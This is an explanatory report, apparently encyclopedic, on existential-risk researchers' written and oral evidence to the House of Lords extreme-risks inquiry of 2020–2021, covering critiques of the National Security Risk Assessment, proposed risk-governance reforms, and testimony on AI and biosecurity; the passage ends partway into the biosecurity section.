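# Existential-risk researchers' evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2020–2021

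## The Lords inquiry and the researchers who gave evidence

In October 2020 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a twelve-member Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine how the government assesses and plans for disasters. Before publishing its report on 3 December 2021, the committee heard from emergency planners, insurers, generals, ministers and three novelists. It also heard from a small group of academics at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. They study global catastrophic risks (risks of severe harm to humanity worldwide) and existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank with links to both institutes, argued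 for similar reforms in the same months.

### The committee and its procedure

A select committee gathers evidence on a subject for the House, publishes conclusions and recommendations, and gets a written reply from the government. It cannot make law or give orders to ministers. Some Lords committees run for years, but the House set this one up for a single inquiry. According to the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee* web page, it ceased to exist when its report came out, so any later pressure on ministers had to come from others.

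The pandemic explains much of the inquiry's timing. Britain's system for assessing risks was well regarded abroad before 2020, yet the government's 2017 public register had put the toll of an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths. The House of Lords committee wrote in its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), that it never intended to hold a COVID-19 inquiry. It asked more broadly whether the government had a reliable system for managing risks and whether that system could adapt to extreme events that nobody had predicted. The committee's formal remit covered only "disruptive national hazards", and its call for evidence defined a hazard as an emergency without malicious intent, but the inquiry also covered deliberate attacks, including biological ones.

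Lord Arbuthnot, a former chair of the House of Commons Defence Committee, led the inquiry. Its other members included Lord Browne and Lord Robertson, both former defence secretaries; Lord Willetts, a former science minister; and Lord Rees, an astronomer and past president of the Royal Society.

On 23 December 2020 the committee published a call for written evidence with twelve questions, which anyone could answer. It asked, among other things, what people understood by "extreme risk", which risks the government's criteria left out, and whether ministries needed more oversight. The House of Lords received 99 pieces of evidence in reply, from organisations as varied as Airbus, Netflix, the British Red Cross and the Aldermaston Women's Peace Camp.

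Oral evidence was by invitation. The committee questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021, starting a month before it called for written evidence. The House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021) transcript shows the format of one session, on biosecurity. Three experts joined by video on the morning of 3 February 2021, and members took turns asking fourteen numbered questions. The public could watch online, and the witnesses could later send corrections to the transcript.

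People who submit written evidence to a committee choose their own argument and can attach references, tables and costings. Witnesses giving oral evidence have to answer the members' questions, some of which on 3 February were about how Britain had handled COVID-19.

The government let committee members read a restricted version of its main risk assessment, on the understanding that their report would not discuss the contents. Nearly everyone who wrote to the committee lacked this access, and outside researchers had to rely largely on the public summary and what officials would tell them.

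### How the government assessed risks in 2019–2021

That document was the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office, ran the exercise every two years. Its public version was the National Risk Register (NRR), which came out most recently on 18 December 2020, a few days before the call for evidence. The 2019 NSRA contained about 130 risks, and the House of Lords described how each one got there:

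1. A ministry scanned its own policy area for risks. The environment ministry, for example, looked for environmental ones.
2. For each risk it wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, set somewhere between the likeliest outcome and the worst possible one. It consulted experts, other ministries, industry and the intelligence services.
3. Independent expert groups, which the Secretariat convened, challenged the scenario.
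4. The ministry filled in a template with scores for the scenario and a note on how uncertain they were.
5. Scientific advisers and committees of officials and ministers reviewed the whole set and signed it off.

The scores decided where a risk sat on a grid of likelihood against impact. Likelihood ran from one to five, and each extra point meant an event was ten times as likely, so the top score represented a likelihood 10,000 times that of the bottom score. Likelihood was assessed over only the next two years. Until 2019 the period had been five years, according to *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission by Sam Hilton, a researcher affiliated with CSER. Hilton also reported that the assessment left out scenarios rarer than one in 100,000 years.

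Impact ran from one to five as well. Assessors looked at human welfare, economic damage, essential services, the environment, public behaviour, security and international relations. For two of the measures, Hilton set out the bands:

| Impact score | Economic cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to £10 million | 1–8 |
| 2 | £10–100 million | 9–40 |
| 3 | £100 million–£1 billion | 41–200 |
| 4 | £1–10 billion | 201–1,000 |
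| 5 | over £10 billion | over 1,000 |

The committee wrote that each point represented a tenfold increase in impact. That fits the money column, but the bands for deaths widen only about fivefold at each step. A disease that killed 100 people would score three. Because the top band has no upper limit, an accident that killed 1,500 and a pandemic that killed 150,000 would both score five.

The House of Lords called the reasonable worst-case scenario a subjective judgement with a high level of uncertainty, useful for planning but not as a guide to what would probably happen. Yet the scores described only that scenario, so the choice of scenario largely determined how serious the risk would look on the grid.

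Each risk then went to a lead government department, which was responsible for preparing for it and whose minister answered for the plans. The Secretariat could advise and act as a kind of referee, but the House of Lords found that the Secretariat had no power to formally audit a department's preparations or interrogate its plans. Local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies drew up their own plans from a restricted paper copy of the assessment.

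In March 2021, while the committee was still conducting its inquiry, the government published the Integrated Review, its statement of security and foreign policy. In it, the government promised to review the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

### Three organisations

CSER is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, the centre's joint submission to the inquiry, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues say CSER's purpose is to study and mitigate risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Its staff work on biotechnology, artificial intelligence, climate change and nuclear weapons, and on foresight methods, which are structured ways of thinking about possible futures.

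FHI was the older of the two academic centres. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from him, including the definition of existential risk that CSER quoted to the committee. By 2020 it had a biosecurity group as well as researchers working on artificial intelligence. The university closed FHI in April 2024.

CLTR, formerly Alpenglow, is a policy organisation that is not part of a university. In April 2024 one of its advisers described it to a UK Parliament committee as an independent think tank based in Whitehall, with teams on biosecurity, artificial intelligence and risk management, that worked to improve the government's capacity to mitigate extreme risks. Its main publication from the time of the inquiry is the June 2021 report *Future Proof*. Its lead authors included Toby Ord, who was a senior research fellow at FHI, and Angus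 Mercer, who was CLTR's chief executive and was affiliated with CSER.

### Who gave evidence, and in whose name

Four of the 85 witnesses were existential-risk researchers who appeared in person. Piers Millett of FHI was the first, speaking in the second session alongside two professors who specialise in risk. Simon (SJ) Beard of CSER took part in a session on the risks of technology with the head of another Cambridge centre, a Rolls-Royce executive and a *Financial Times* journalist. Cassidy Nelson of FHI and Catherine Rhodes spoke at the biosecurity session.

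The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counts Rhodes's appearance among its contributions because she was its executive director. But she spoke to the committee as a senior research associate of a different body, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge (BioRISC), which also made its own submission.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) sent one unified written submission. Hilton wrote separately under his own name, drawing on a 2020 paper he wrote with Caroline Baylon, which was based on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants. CSER also describes a detailed paper on foresight techniques by a group led by Clarissa Rios Rojas, but the witness list in the committee's report has no entry for it under CSER's name.

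FHI staff submitted evidence as individuals, not on behalf of the institute. Toby Ord's *Three lines of defence*, dated 27 January 2021, proposed new posts and units in government, and Nelson wrote a submission with her colleague Gregory Lewis. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, indexes Ord's document under the institute. The committee's own list more accurately puts it under his name.

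| Who | Body | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piers Millett | FHI | Oral, questions 15–27 | Risk assessment in general |
| Simon (SJ) Beard | CSER | Oral, questions 42–52 | Risks of technology, including artificial intelligence |
| Cassidy Nelson | FHI | Oral, questions 92–105 | Biosecurity |
| Catherine Rhodes | BioRISC; also executive director of CSER | Oral, questions 92–105 | Biosecurity |
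| Avin and colleagues | CSER | Written, RSK0063 | Defining, classifying and responding to extreme risks |
| Clarissa Rios Rojas and colleagues | CSER | Written paper, no entry under CSER in the witness list | Foresight techniques |
| Hilton | Own name; CSER research affiliate | Written, RSK0092 | The NSRA and government planning |
| Ord | Own name; FHI senior research fellow | Written, RSK0033 | A new structure for managing extreme risks |
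| Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis | Own names; FHI | Written, RSK0045 | Biosecurity |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is missing from the table because neither the committee's witness list nor the Parallel Parliament index has a submission under that name or under Alpenglow. It may still have contributed something. A later post on its website about the government's biological security strategy mentions "our submission" to this committee, and eleven of the 99 reference numbers appear in neither list. But there is no published submission to assess. *Future Proof* was a public report addressed to government at large, so it counts as advocacy by CLTR and not as evidence to the inquiry.

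These submissions were also less independent of one another than the number of names suggests. Ord reprinted excerpts from Hilton and Baylon's paper to explain what was wrong with the NSRA, so the criticisms of it that he and Hilton share come mostly from one analysis. He took his costed recommendations from experts at both FHI and CSER, and then became a lead author of *Future Proof*.

### Ties between the researchers and the committee

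Some committee members belonged to the same network as the researchers they questioned. Members of a Lords committee must declare relevant interests, and three of the twelve declared in the House of Lords report that they had a connection with CSER. Lord Rees, one of the centre's founders, listed his involvement in research there. Lord Browne and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers. Browne also told the biosecurity session that he worked closely with BioRISC, which Rhodes was representing. No member declared a tie to FHI or CLTR.

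Rees, a member of the committee, had the closest connection to the researchers. Hilton disclosed that he had written the 2020 paper while working for Rees to advocate for the committee's creation, and that the paper tried to answer many of the questions the committee later asked. In their evidence, Avin and colleagues recommended classifying catastrophes with a scheme from a 2018 article that Rees had co-written.

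CSER was not the only organisation with such overlaps. Arbuthnot advised a council concerned with threats to the electricity grid, and the council submitted evidence. Lord Clement-Jones sat on the advisory board of Airmic, an association of risk managers whose submission was among the 99. The Lords choose members who know a subject, and such people tend to know its experts. All these interests were on the public record.

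The CSER ties do make influence harder to trace. The committee drafted its report in private, and Rees could press a view there whether or not anyone had submitted it as evidence. If a recommendation resembles part of CSER's submission, the submission may have persuaded the committee, or Rees may have held that view before the inquiry began.

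## The researchers' case for assessing global catastrophes

The researchers agreed that the government's risk assessment handled the largest disasters badly, but they defined extreme risks differently. Hilton included events that could kill thousands of people, harm tens of thousands or do significant lasting damage. CSER set a much higher threshold, at global catastrophes. Avin and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed threshold for these. Some authors count only disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, while others use a threshold of 10 million deaths. The Black Death would qualify, but COVID-19 had killed just over two million people, about 0.025% of the world's population, when they wrote in January 2021, and so met neither threshold at that point.

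Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which CSER used, covers both extinction and the permanent loss of the potential for "desirable future development". Humanity cannot recover from such an event, so there is no past case to learn from, and any response has to come beforehand. Avin and colleagues asked the committee to ensure that whatever process the government used for floods and terrorist attacks could also handle risks of this size.

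### Systems instead of single hazards

CSER proposed analysing a catastrophe in three parts: a critical system that a threat pushes past its safety limits, a mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. A critical system is one whose ordinary operation helps humanity survive in its present form. CSER sorted these systems into seven levels, from the physical conditions of a habitable planet up to institutions and technologies.

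Its main example is a pandemic. The critical system is human anatomy, because a pathogen attacks some vital part of the body and kills a large share of the people it infects. Transport networks and human contact then carry it around the world. The outbreak becomes a catastrophe if governments fail to identify and contain it quickly enough. All three conditions have to hold. A very lethal disease that hardly spreads stays local, and one that spreads easily may still die out if doctors spot it early. On this analysis, a government can intervene at several points. Vaccines protect the body, limits on travel and contact slow the spread, and disease surveillance gives officials more time to respond.

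Climate change fits the same pattern. Greenhouse gases damage agriculture, the global weather system spreads the effects, and conflicting interests stop countries from dealing with them.

A list of separate hazards obscures these connections, and Avin and colleagues called focusing on single hazards "dangerously simplistic". An earthquake is a serious risk only where people have built infrastructure that it can bring down. People tend to remember the Fukushima nuclear accident as a natural disaster, and so miss its political and legal lessons. CSER wanted assessors to ask how heat stress and sea-level rise would each combine with food shortages, wars or attempts to engineer the climate. It saw little point in debating whether either was extreme enough on its own.

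CSER recommended shifting money towards strengthening the systems that many different disasters would strain, including power, food, mental health support and information sharing. It was particularly worried that political polarisation and new technologies might prevent democracies from reaching informed collective decisions in a crisis. It thought a technical fix for one hazard would do little if weaknesses like that remained.

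The approach is harder to run than a register, though. A ministry can take charge of a flood scenario and score it, but it is much less obvious which ministry would take charge of collective decision-making. CSER also did not explain how officials should rank weak systems.

CSER's other theme was global justice. It argued on practical grounds that injustice aggravates particular hazards such as climate change and international conflict, makes societies more vulnerable and hinders efforts to reduce risk. It also argued on moral grounds that many of the people a catastrophe would harm cannot demand anything of those who cause it, because they lack power or have not been born. Countries also differ in how much they contribute to climate change and how much they stand to suffer, which makes it hard to say who should pay to prevent it. Avin and colleagues pointed to two ideas from earlier CSER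 work: an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, and a duty on government to consider the long-term risks of its policies.

The researchers wanted risk assessment to start early in the development and purchase of new technology, especially for defence. They also saw potential allies in "universal owners", institutional investors whose holdings are so broad that they cannot avoid a general crisis by choosing different shares. Since no country can manage global risks alone, they asked the UK to map the existing international bodies and agreements, find the gaps and help to fill them.

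CSER's most practical offer was its experience with foresight:

- For threats to ecosystems, its researchers use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study a question, compare their reasoning and give estimates, which the organisers combine.
- To set research priorities, they ask specialists to identify the most important open questions, as they had just done for UK biosecurity.
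- For technologies close to use, they hold regular exercises with a varied group of experts and a "red team", whose job is to challenge the others and think of ways things could go wrong.
- For more distant technologies, they combine theory with surveys to find milestones worth watching.
- To keep up with new research, they run a system that uses volunteers and machine learning to pick out relevant papers.

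Avin and colleagues wanted government to do this kind of work regularly and openly, and above all across risk areas as well as within them. *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations*, a separate CSER submission by a group led by Rios Rojas, also called for broad participation. It described the methods as demonstrably useful but acknowledged that CSER was still building its ability to evaluate which worked best.

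### What the government's assessment left out

Hilton started with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and went through its faults one by one. He conducted most of his twelve interviews with civil servants before COVID-19, and added a review of Britain's past pandemic planning.

He thought the two-year window was too short for any danger that builds slowly. Disinformation had been growing for years, but it entered the public register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone masts. Even protection against familiar dangers such as floods and wildfires can take many years to plan and build.

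While preparing the document, officials in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat considered scenarios expected less than once in 100,000 years but did not list them. Hilton objected that some of these events could kill millions of people in the UK and might be cheap to prepare for. His example was a supervolcanic eruption that stopped food production worldwide, which has a likelihood right at that threshold. Citing research by Denkenberger and Pearce, he suggested stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that could turn wood into food for people.

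He called the cut-off inconsistent with other safety rules, because the safety regulator asks nuclear power stations to keep each member of the public's yearly risk of death below about the same level. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because even a one-in-100,000-year disaster that killed everyone in the country would add no more to each person's yearly risk than the nuclear limit allows. The case for stricter treatment therefore has to rest on how many people would die at once.

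His point about uncertainty is stronger. A cut-off works only if assessors can estimate likelihood reasonably well. They can't do this for new or poorly understood dangers, so they may exclude a risk based on a guess.

Hilton found that in practice they relied heavily on recent events. The assessment first included volcanic ash in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although there was good evidence of the threat from the 1700s. Pandemic estimates drew on the 1918 influenza, SARS and Ebola, but not on the cholera and plague epidemics of earlier centuries.

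Hilton blamed these gaps for the government's low estimate of deaths from new infectious diseases. The officials he interviewed thought the 2017 figure had been reasonable on the evidence of the time. He disagreed, and pointed to a 2016 World Economic Forum report that warned a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions. The health department had concentrated on influenza, and its 2011 strategy discussed isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but not lockdowns. Hilton argued that a flexible plan would have considered lockdowns, whether or not they work. He cited the Thames Estuary 2100 plan as an example of flexibility, because planners can adapt it as they learn how fast the sea is rising.

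Piers Millett of FHI saw a political reason for this neglect. He told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that people who think in parliamentary terms and five-year plans easily focus on how likely a risk is and forget its impact. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has the same average annual toll as one that is certain to kill 1,000 every year, but most governments will complete a five-year term without seeing the rarer event.

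### Worst cases and a score that stopped at five

Hilton suspected that officials chose their reasonable worst-case scenarios partly by asking what the government could be expected to prepare for. He quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told a House of Commons committee in 2011 how the influenza scenario came about. The worst case was a bird flu that passed easily between people and killed 60% of those infected. Planners considered that "almost unpreparable for" and instead used the 1918 influenza, which the health service could plan for at a reasonable cost.

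A planner might well need such a scenario, but Hilton objected that the NSRA then used it to compare risks, as though it were an objective measure of the danger. He noticed a similar problem in the 2020 register, where a financial crisis appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates. Those estimates put the cost of a crisis at 63% of GDP, or about £1.2 trillion.

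The cap on scores made large risks look smaller still. To show how much it hid, Hilton imagined extending the scale beyond five. Continuing the existing bands, with costs rising tenfold per point and deaths about fivefold, gives these figures:

| Impact score | Economic cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £10–100 billion | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | £100 billion–£1 trillion | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | £1–10 trillion | 25,001–125,000 |
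| 8 | £10–100 trillion | 125,001–625,000 |

When Hilton wrote in February 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK. On his bands, that scores seven, rising to eight once deaths pass 125,000. The 2008 financial crisis, which cost over £1 trillion, also scores seven. His argument does not depend on the exact width of the bands, because if the death bands rose tenfold per point, as the cost bands do, 100,000 deaths would be the boundary between six and seven. A disaster that met CSER's higher threshold within the UK, by killing a tenth of the population, would score ten on his bands.

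Hilton also doubted that the scores were comparable across categories. He could not tell how officials made sure that a five for harm to human welfare was as bad as a five for harm to security.

### Who should answer for the plans

Hilton took many of his remedies from business. Large firms often use "three lines of defence". Staff throughout the company manage the risks in their own work, a Chief Risk Officer on the board oversees them, and auditors with some independence check that the system works. Government had something like the first line, since each risk belonged to a department. But Hilton found no central mechanism to make departments write adequate plans, and no pool of experts to help them. He proposed an independent Government Chief Risk Officer with a supporting unit.

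He also suggested writing two scenarios for every risk. One would show the damage if nobody did anything to manage it, so that officials could compare risks fairly. The other would show the damage remaining after all planned precautions, so that ministers could see how much they had chosen to accept. A bird flu with 60% mortality would then at least appear in the comparison, even if nobody could do much about it.

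Hilton also wanted vulnerability assessments, which look at where the country is exposed and how well existing measures would work. These do not need a two-year window or a precise likelihood, and they are the part of his submission closest to CSER's systems approach.

He proposed independent review on the model of Switzerland, where the government sends its national assessment to the Paul Scherrer Institute for a second opinion. This would help with another problem his interviewees raised, that departments might exaggerate or play down risks to affect their priority. He also favoured publishing numerical estimates, as the Office for Budget Responsibility does with its economic forecasts. He had been able to make much of his own criticism only because the government had published its figure for disease deaths.

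Despite these problems, Hilton thought the UK managed risk better than most countries and had been a world leader. He cited the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rated the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic but found significant weaknesses everywhere. The rating is only modestly reassuring, given his criticism of Britain's pandemic plans.

Hilton also contributed the risk-management chapter of CLTR's *Future Proof*, so it is no surprise that the chapter repeats his diagnosis. What Ord and Mercer added was a detailed design:

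- **Departments** would get Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants, and ministers would remain accountable for their risks.
- **An Office of Risk Management**, under a Chief Risk Officer, would assign risks to ministers, check their plans and run regular vulnerability assessments.
- **A National Extreme Risks Institute**, independent of government and accountable to Parliament, would audit the work and publish its own assessments. An endowment would protect it from spending cuts.

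They put the cost at £8.3 million a year. They conceded that the new bodies could end up working in isolation, and proposed an oversight committee to connect them. Giving the auditing to the National Audit Office would be cheaper, but the office would lack expertise in extreme risks. The chapter also called for a permanent red team in government (£800,000 a year), a new authority for the safety of defence software (£5 million a year) and a review of the discount rate, which determines how much weight the Treasury gives to future costs and benefits.

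Ord had sent the committee nearly the same plan as the one in FHI's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) in January 2021, also costing £8.26 million. The important difference was that he put a new Deputy National Security Adviser in charge instead of a Chief Risk Officer. About half the money would pay for staff and offices, and the rest would fund the first reforms.

The researchers often worked together but had different priorities. CSER wrote mostly about how catastrophes arise and who suffers from them, and did not ask for a Chief Risk Officer. Hilton and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) concentrated on accountability inside government. CLTR's website lists private-sector risk management and the academic study of existential risk among its inspirations, and *Future Proof* clearly draws on both. Several of Ord's proposed units would each cover one field, such as biological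 security or extreme climate change, which is close to the hazard-by-hazard approach that CSER criticised.

Ord and Hilton also differed over numbers. Ord opened his case with an estimate that humanity faces a roughly one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, with almost all of the risk coming from human activity. He described the underlying figures as rough personal estimates that other experts would disagree with. Hilton warned that very uncertain likelihoods give a false impression of precision. His case for reform does not depend on Ord's estimate, since two disasters in 20 years had already exceeded the top of the scale.

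### An objection from inside the field

In December 2021, the month of the committee's report, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised the assumptions behind much of this work in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). CSER's submission cites several of Kemp's articles. Cremer and Kemp objected above all to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits with the view that morality means maximising total well-being, including that of the vast numbers who might live in the far future.

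Cremer and Kemp found these values in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In the paper CSER quoted, Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. They doubted that many people would agree.

CSER's submission is open to this criticism because it adopted the definition without discussing who decides which futures are desirable. But little else in the submission depends on who decides. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction.

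Cremer and Kemp also complained that the field studied a few selected hazards and neglected the vulnerabilities that make them dangerous. CSER had told the committee much the same thing eleven months earlier. Cremer and Kemp mentioned the classification behind CSER's three-part analysis as one of the few alternatives, but said that it had been little used and did not account for the harm that responses to a risk can do.

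Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers and mass surveillance. They cited a study of natural disasters by Bjørnskov and Voigt, which found more deaths where governments made greater use of emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. CSER's submission did not discuss emergency powers.

Avin and colleagues wanted policies that could win "meaningful and authentic support from across society", and dialogue between groups with different ideas of justice. Cremer and Kemp wanted more democratic control, with citizens' assemblies examining proposals and a wider public approving them. They argued that diverse groups make fewer mistakes and that voters will not readily accept risks to their own lives.

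They said that prominent scholars of existential risk advised the UK government through channels including CLTR, and criticised *Future Proof* for backing research into safe AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. An institute accountable to Parliament is very different from the emergency rule they feared. Their worry that a small, well-funded group would have too much influence is harder to dismiss. Ord had told the committee that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million to the new bodies and that about 20 experts were interested in working there. People from the same small field could have designed, partly funded and staffed the institute that audited the government's plans.

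## The evidence on artificial intelligence and engineered diseases

The House of Lords committee also examined several risks as case studies, including artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity. Most of the AI evidence concerned existing systems and society's growing dependence on them, and the advice was fairly general. The biosecurity witnesses worried more about laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and they could point to promises the government had made in 2018 and not kept.

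### Four witnesses on technology

On 13 January 2021, Simon (SJ) Beard of CSER gave evidence by video with three other witnesses. Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies AI. Caroline Gorski ran R2 Data Labs, the data business of Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) contains the transcript of their answers to eleven numbered questions.

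Cave explained why AI fits badly into a list of risks. The government's assessment covered cyberattacks and disinformation, which are fairly distinct uses of digital technology. Cave compared AI to the steam engine, saying that a committee studying steam 200 years ago might have made rules about exploding engines and missed the industrialisation of war, the growth of cities, and communism and fascism. AI could likewise make many existing dangers worse. Automating hospitals and energy grids may make them more complex and harder to oversee. Driverless lorries could put millions of people out of work and feed the kind of politics that had led to the storming of the US Capitol a week earlier.

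Cave also complained that the assessment mixed up causes, such as cyberattacks, with outcomes, such as civil unrest. He wanted officials to start with a few outcomes to avoid, then ask every department how technology might help bring them about. This would catch effects that a single AI scenario would miss. But officials would have to judge the likelihood of outcomes with many possible causes, and he did not say how.

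Thornhill worried most about cyberattacks, because they can disable many other services at once. Asked whether the government was ready for them, he said he had "absolutely no idea". He had also been trying out GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and expected such systems to multiply disinformation.

Beard did not want the committee to concentrate on computers. The food supply depends on agricultural technology, and generating electricity drives climate change. Computer systems can also fail because of bugs, accidents and natural disasters. When Lord Rees asked whether AI would start an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders, Beard replied that the two sides had been in one for 30 or 40 years. AI was making it easier to exploit people, often the weakest point in a system, by deceiving them or finding out things they thought were private.

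Gorski had experience of running AI where failures can kill. Rolls-Royce had used it to monitor aircraft engines since about 1999, and in December 2020 it published the Aletheia Framework, a set of checks for industrial AI. She told the House of Lords committee that people talked a lot about whether algorithms were fair, but too little about whether they were trustworthy or safe. By trustworthy she meant that developers can show a system will behave as they expect throughout its life, which requires them to watch for "drift" as it keeps learning. A trustworthy system can still reliably do harm if its makers programmed it to. Safety concerns the effects on people, including psychological and political harm, so she thought the question of safety applied to YouTube as much as to Tesla.

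| Witness | Main concerns about AI | Period | Single recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | Deception in cyberattacks; new systems interacting with later ones | Act now on risks that will take years to develop fully | Make safety and ethics as basic to AI and biotechnology as to bridge-building |
| Cave | Opaque critical systems, job losses, disinformation | Under way, with no dates | Assess outcomes to avoid, not particular technologies |
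| Gorski | Systems that drift or harm people | Present use | Bring more voices into the discussion of AI ethics and risk |
| Thornhill | Cyberattacks and mass disinformation | Under way, and very hard to forecast | Hold national resilience exercises like Sweden's, but include ordinary citizens |

The four disagreed mildly about how much Britain could do alone. Gorski said no country could solve AI risks by itself, because the networks that produce them cross borders. Cave thought the government could do most of what was needed at home, by preparing workers for disruption and making public services more resilient, although international standards for responsible AI would help. Thornhill agreed that cooperation was desirable, but said his readers told him multilateralism was dead whenever he called for new international institutions. He thought the planned online harms law was a good example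 of what one country could do. Beard argued that Britain could attract talent and gain influence by leading on global risks.

Cave also thought the Cabinet Office already had enough oversight of departments and mainly needed to coordinate them better, which conflicts with Hilton's case for a Chief Risk Officer.

Witnesses said little about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Thornhill mentioned existential risk only to show that experts disagree about it, citing the opposing views of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Cave said the AI of the day was closer to "big data" than to *The Terminator*. Beard compared teaching the public about AI to teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when physicists did not yet understand it well themselves. Nobody suggested when AI might match human abilities.

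### Beard on foresight

Lord Willetts asked whether the government should do more horizon scanning. Beard said yes, but warned the House of Lords committee about the "hype" around it. Trained "superforecasters" can make very good predictions about 12 months ahead. Beyond that, Beard knew of no real evidence that any individual does better than anyone else.

Foresight can combine the knowledge of people who see different parts of a problem. Beard described a process in which members of a varied group share what they know with one another, then follow a fixed procedure to reach common judgements. This fails if people defer to supposed experts or think the exercise cannot change anything. Participants also need protection when they speak up, which Beard expected government to find difficult to provide. The most important condition was transparency. Outsiders should be able to see how an exercise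 worked and how it affected decisions, so that anyone wrongly left out could say so and join the next one.

CSER had found a need for foresight at the Ministry of Defence, which assessed the risks of new technology when buying it, but only under current conditions. Nobody asked how the equipment would interact with other technology 10, 20 or 30 years later. If Beard was right about the limits of prediction, buyers could not use foresight to answer that question with any confidence, but it could make them consider more possibilities.

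Beard also said that civil servants wanted to do more of this work but that practice lagged behind. Practice on AI has since progressed. The Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in 2025, and has followed it with *AI Scenarios 2030*. The office reports that people across government have used the earlier set widely, but that does not show whether outsiders can see what difference the scenarios made to decisions.

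### Proposals for governing AI

CSER's written submission included more specific AI proposals than Beard's testimony, though most were only a sentence or two long. Avin and colleagues wanted Britain to take an early lead on international bans and arms control agreements for military AI, especially where new technology intersects with nuclear forces. They noted that Britain had done something similar for biological weapons. They also asked the government to hold people accountable for high-technology systems throughout each system's life, particularly in the armed forces.

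The researchers recommended investment in regulation, auditing and academic research so that outsiders could check AI developers' work and users would have some basis for deciding whom to trust. They worried that competition or conflicting incentives might make developers more likely to release an unsafe system.

CSER thought there was a "window of opportunity" to set international norms for AI. It did not simply ask for a new global body, because putting governance in one institution involves trade-offs over who holds power, who takes part and how well the institution adapts. Avin and colleagues also wanted cooperation across cultures and more productive debate about current and future AI policy problems.

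Jess Whittlestone of CSER, who had worked on that submission, also contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* with Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of FHI. The chapter in Ord and Mercer divides the dangers of existing AI into misuse, such as faked videos for political disruption; accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road; and structural risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. It makes five recommendations:

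- Monitor AI progress and its effects on society (£600,000 a year).
- Bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service (£1.5 million a year).
- Commit to keeping AI out of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, and promote the same rule abroad.
- Test the safety and security of computer and AI systems from development to retirement, partly by having friendly hackers attack them (£200,000 a year).
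- Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

The last of these mattered in practice because the ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", which no weapon in development could do. Britain could therefore discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations using a definition that excluded every weapon anyone was likely to build soon.

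These recommendations overlap with CSER's, but the chapter turns arms control near nuclear forces into a promise that Britain could make alone, and lifetime accountability into a schedule of tests. CSER went further on commercial developers, for whom the AI chapter proposes no regulator or independent audits. A later chapter, to which Haydn Belfield of CSER contributed, comes closer to CSER's position by recommending £35 million a year of free computing power for researchers, partly so that they could scrutinise commercial systems.

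*Future Proof* gives little attention to loss of control, though more than the rest of the AI evidence does. Ord and Mercer cite a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of general human-level AI was 2040, and they call such a system an extreme risk if its objectives do not match human ones. None of the five recommendations deals with that danger directly, though monitoring might give some warning of it. The research chapter does, by proposing public funding for work on alignment (training AI to pursue the goals its designers intended) and on ways to inspect AI systems and make them reliable, but it does not specify an amount. CSER's submission does not mention loss of control over AI. The researchers gave the government much more advice on misuse, accidents and military competition than on loss of control, the danger most specific to advanced AI.

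### A biosecurity strategy without a plan

In 2018 the government published a Biological Security Strategy that covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The researchers mostly approved of its scope but criticised the government's follow-up. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Piers Millett of FHI said officials had rigorously reviewed their existing work. But he had seen no public plan for carrying out the strategy, and knew of no consultation with experts outside government.

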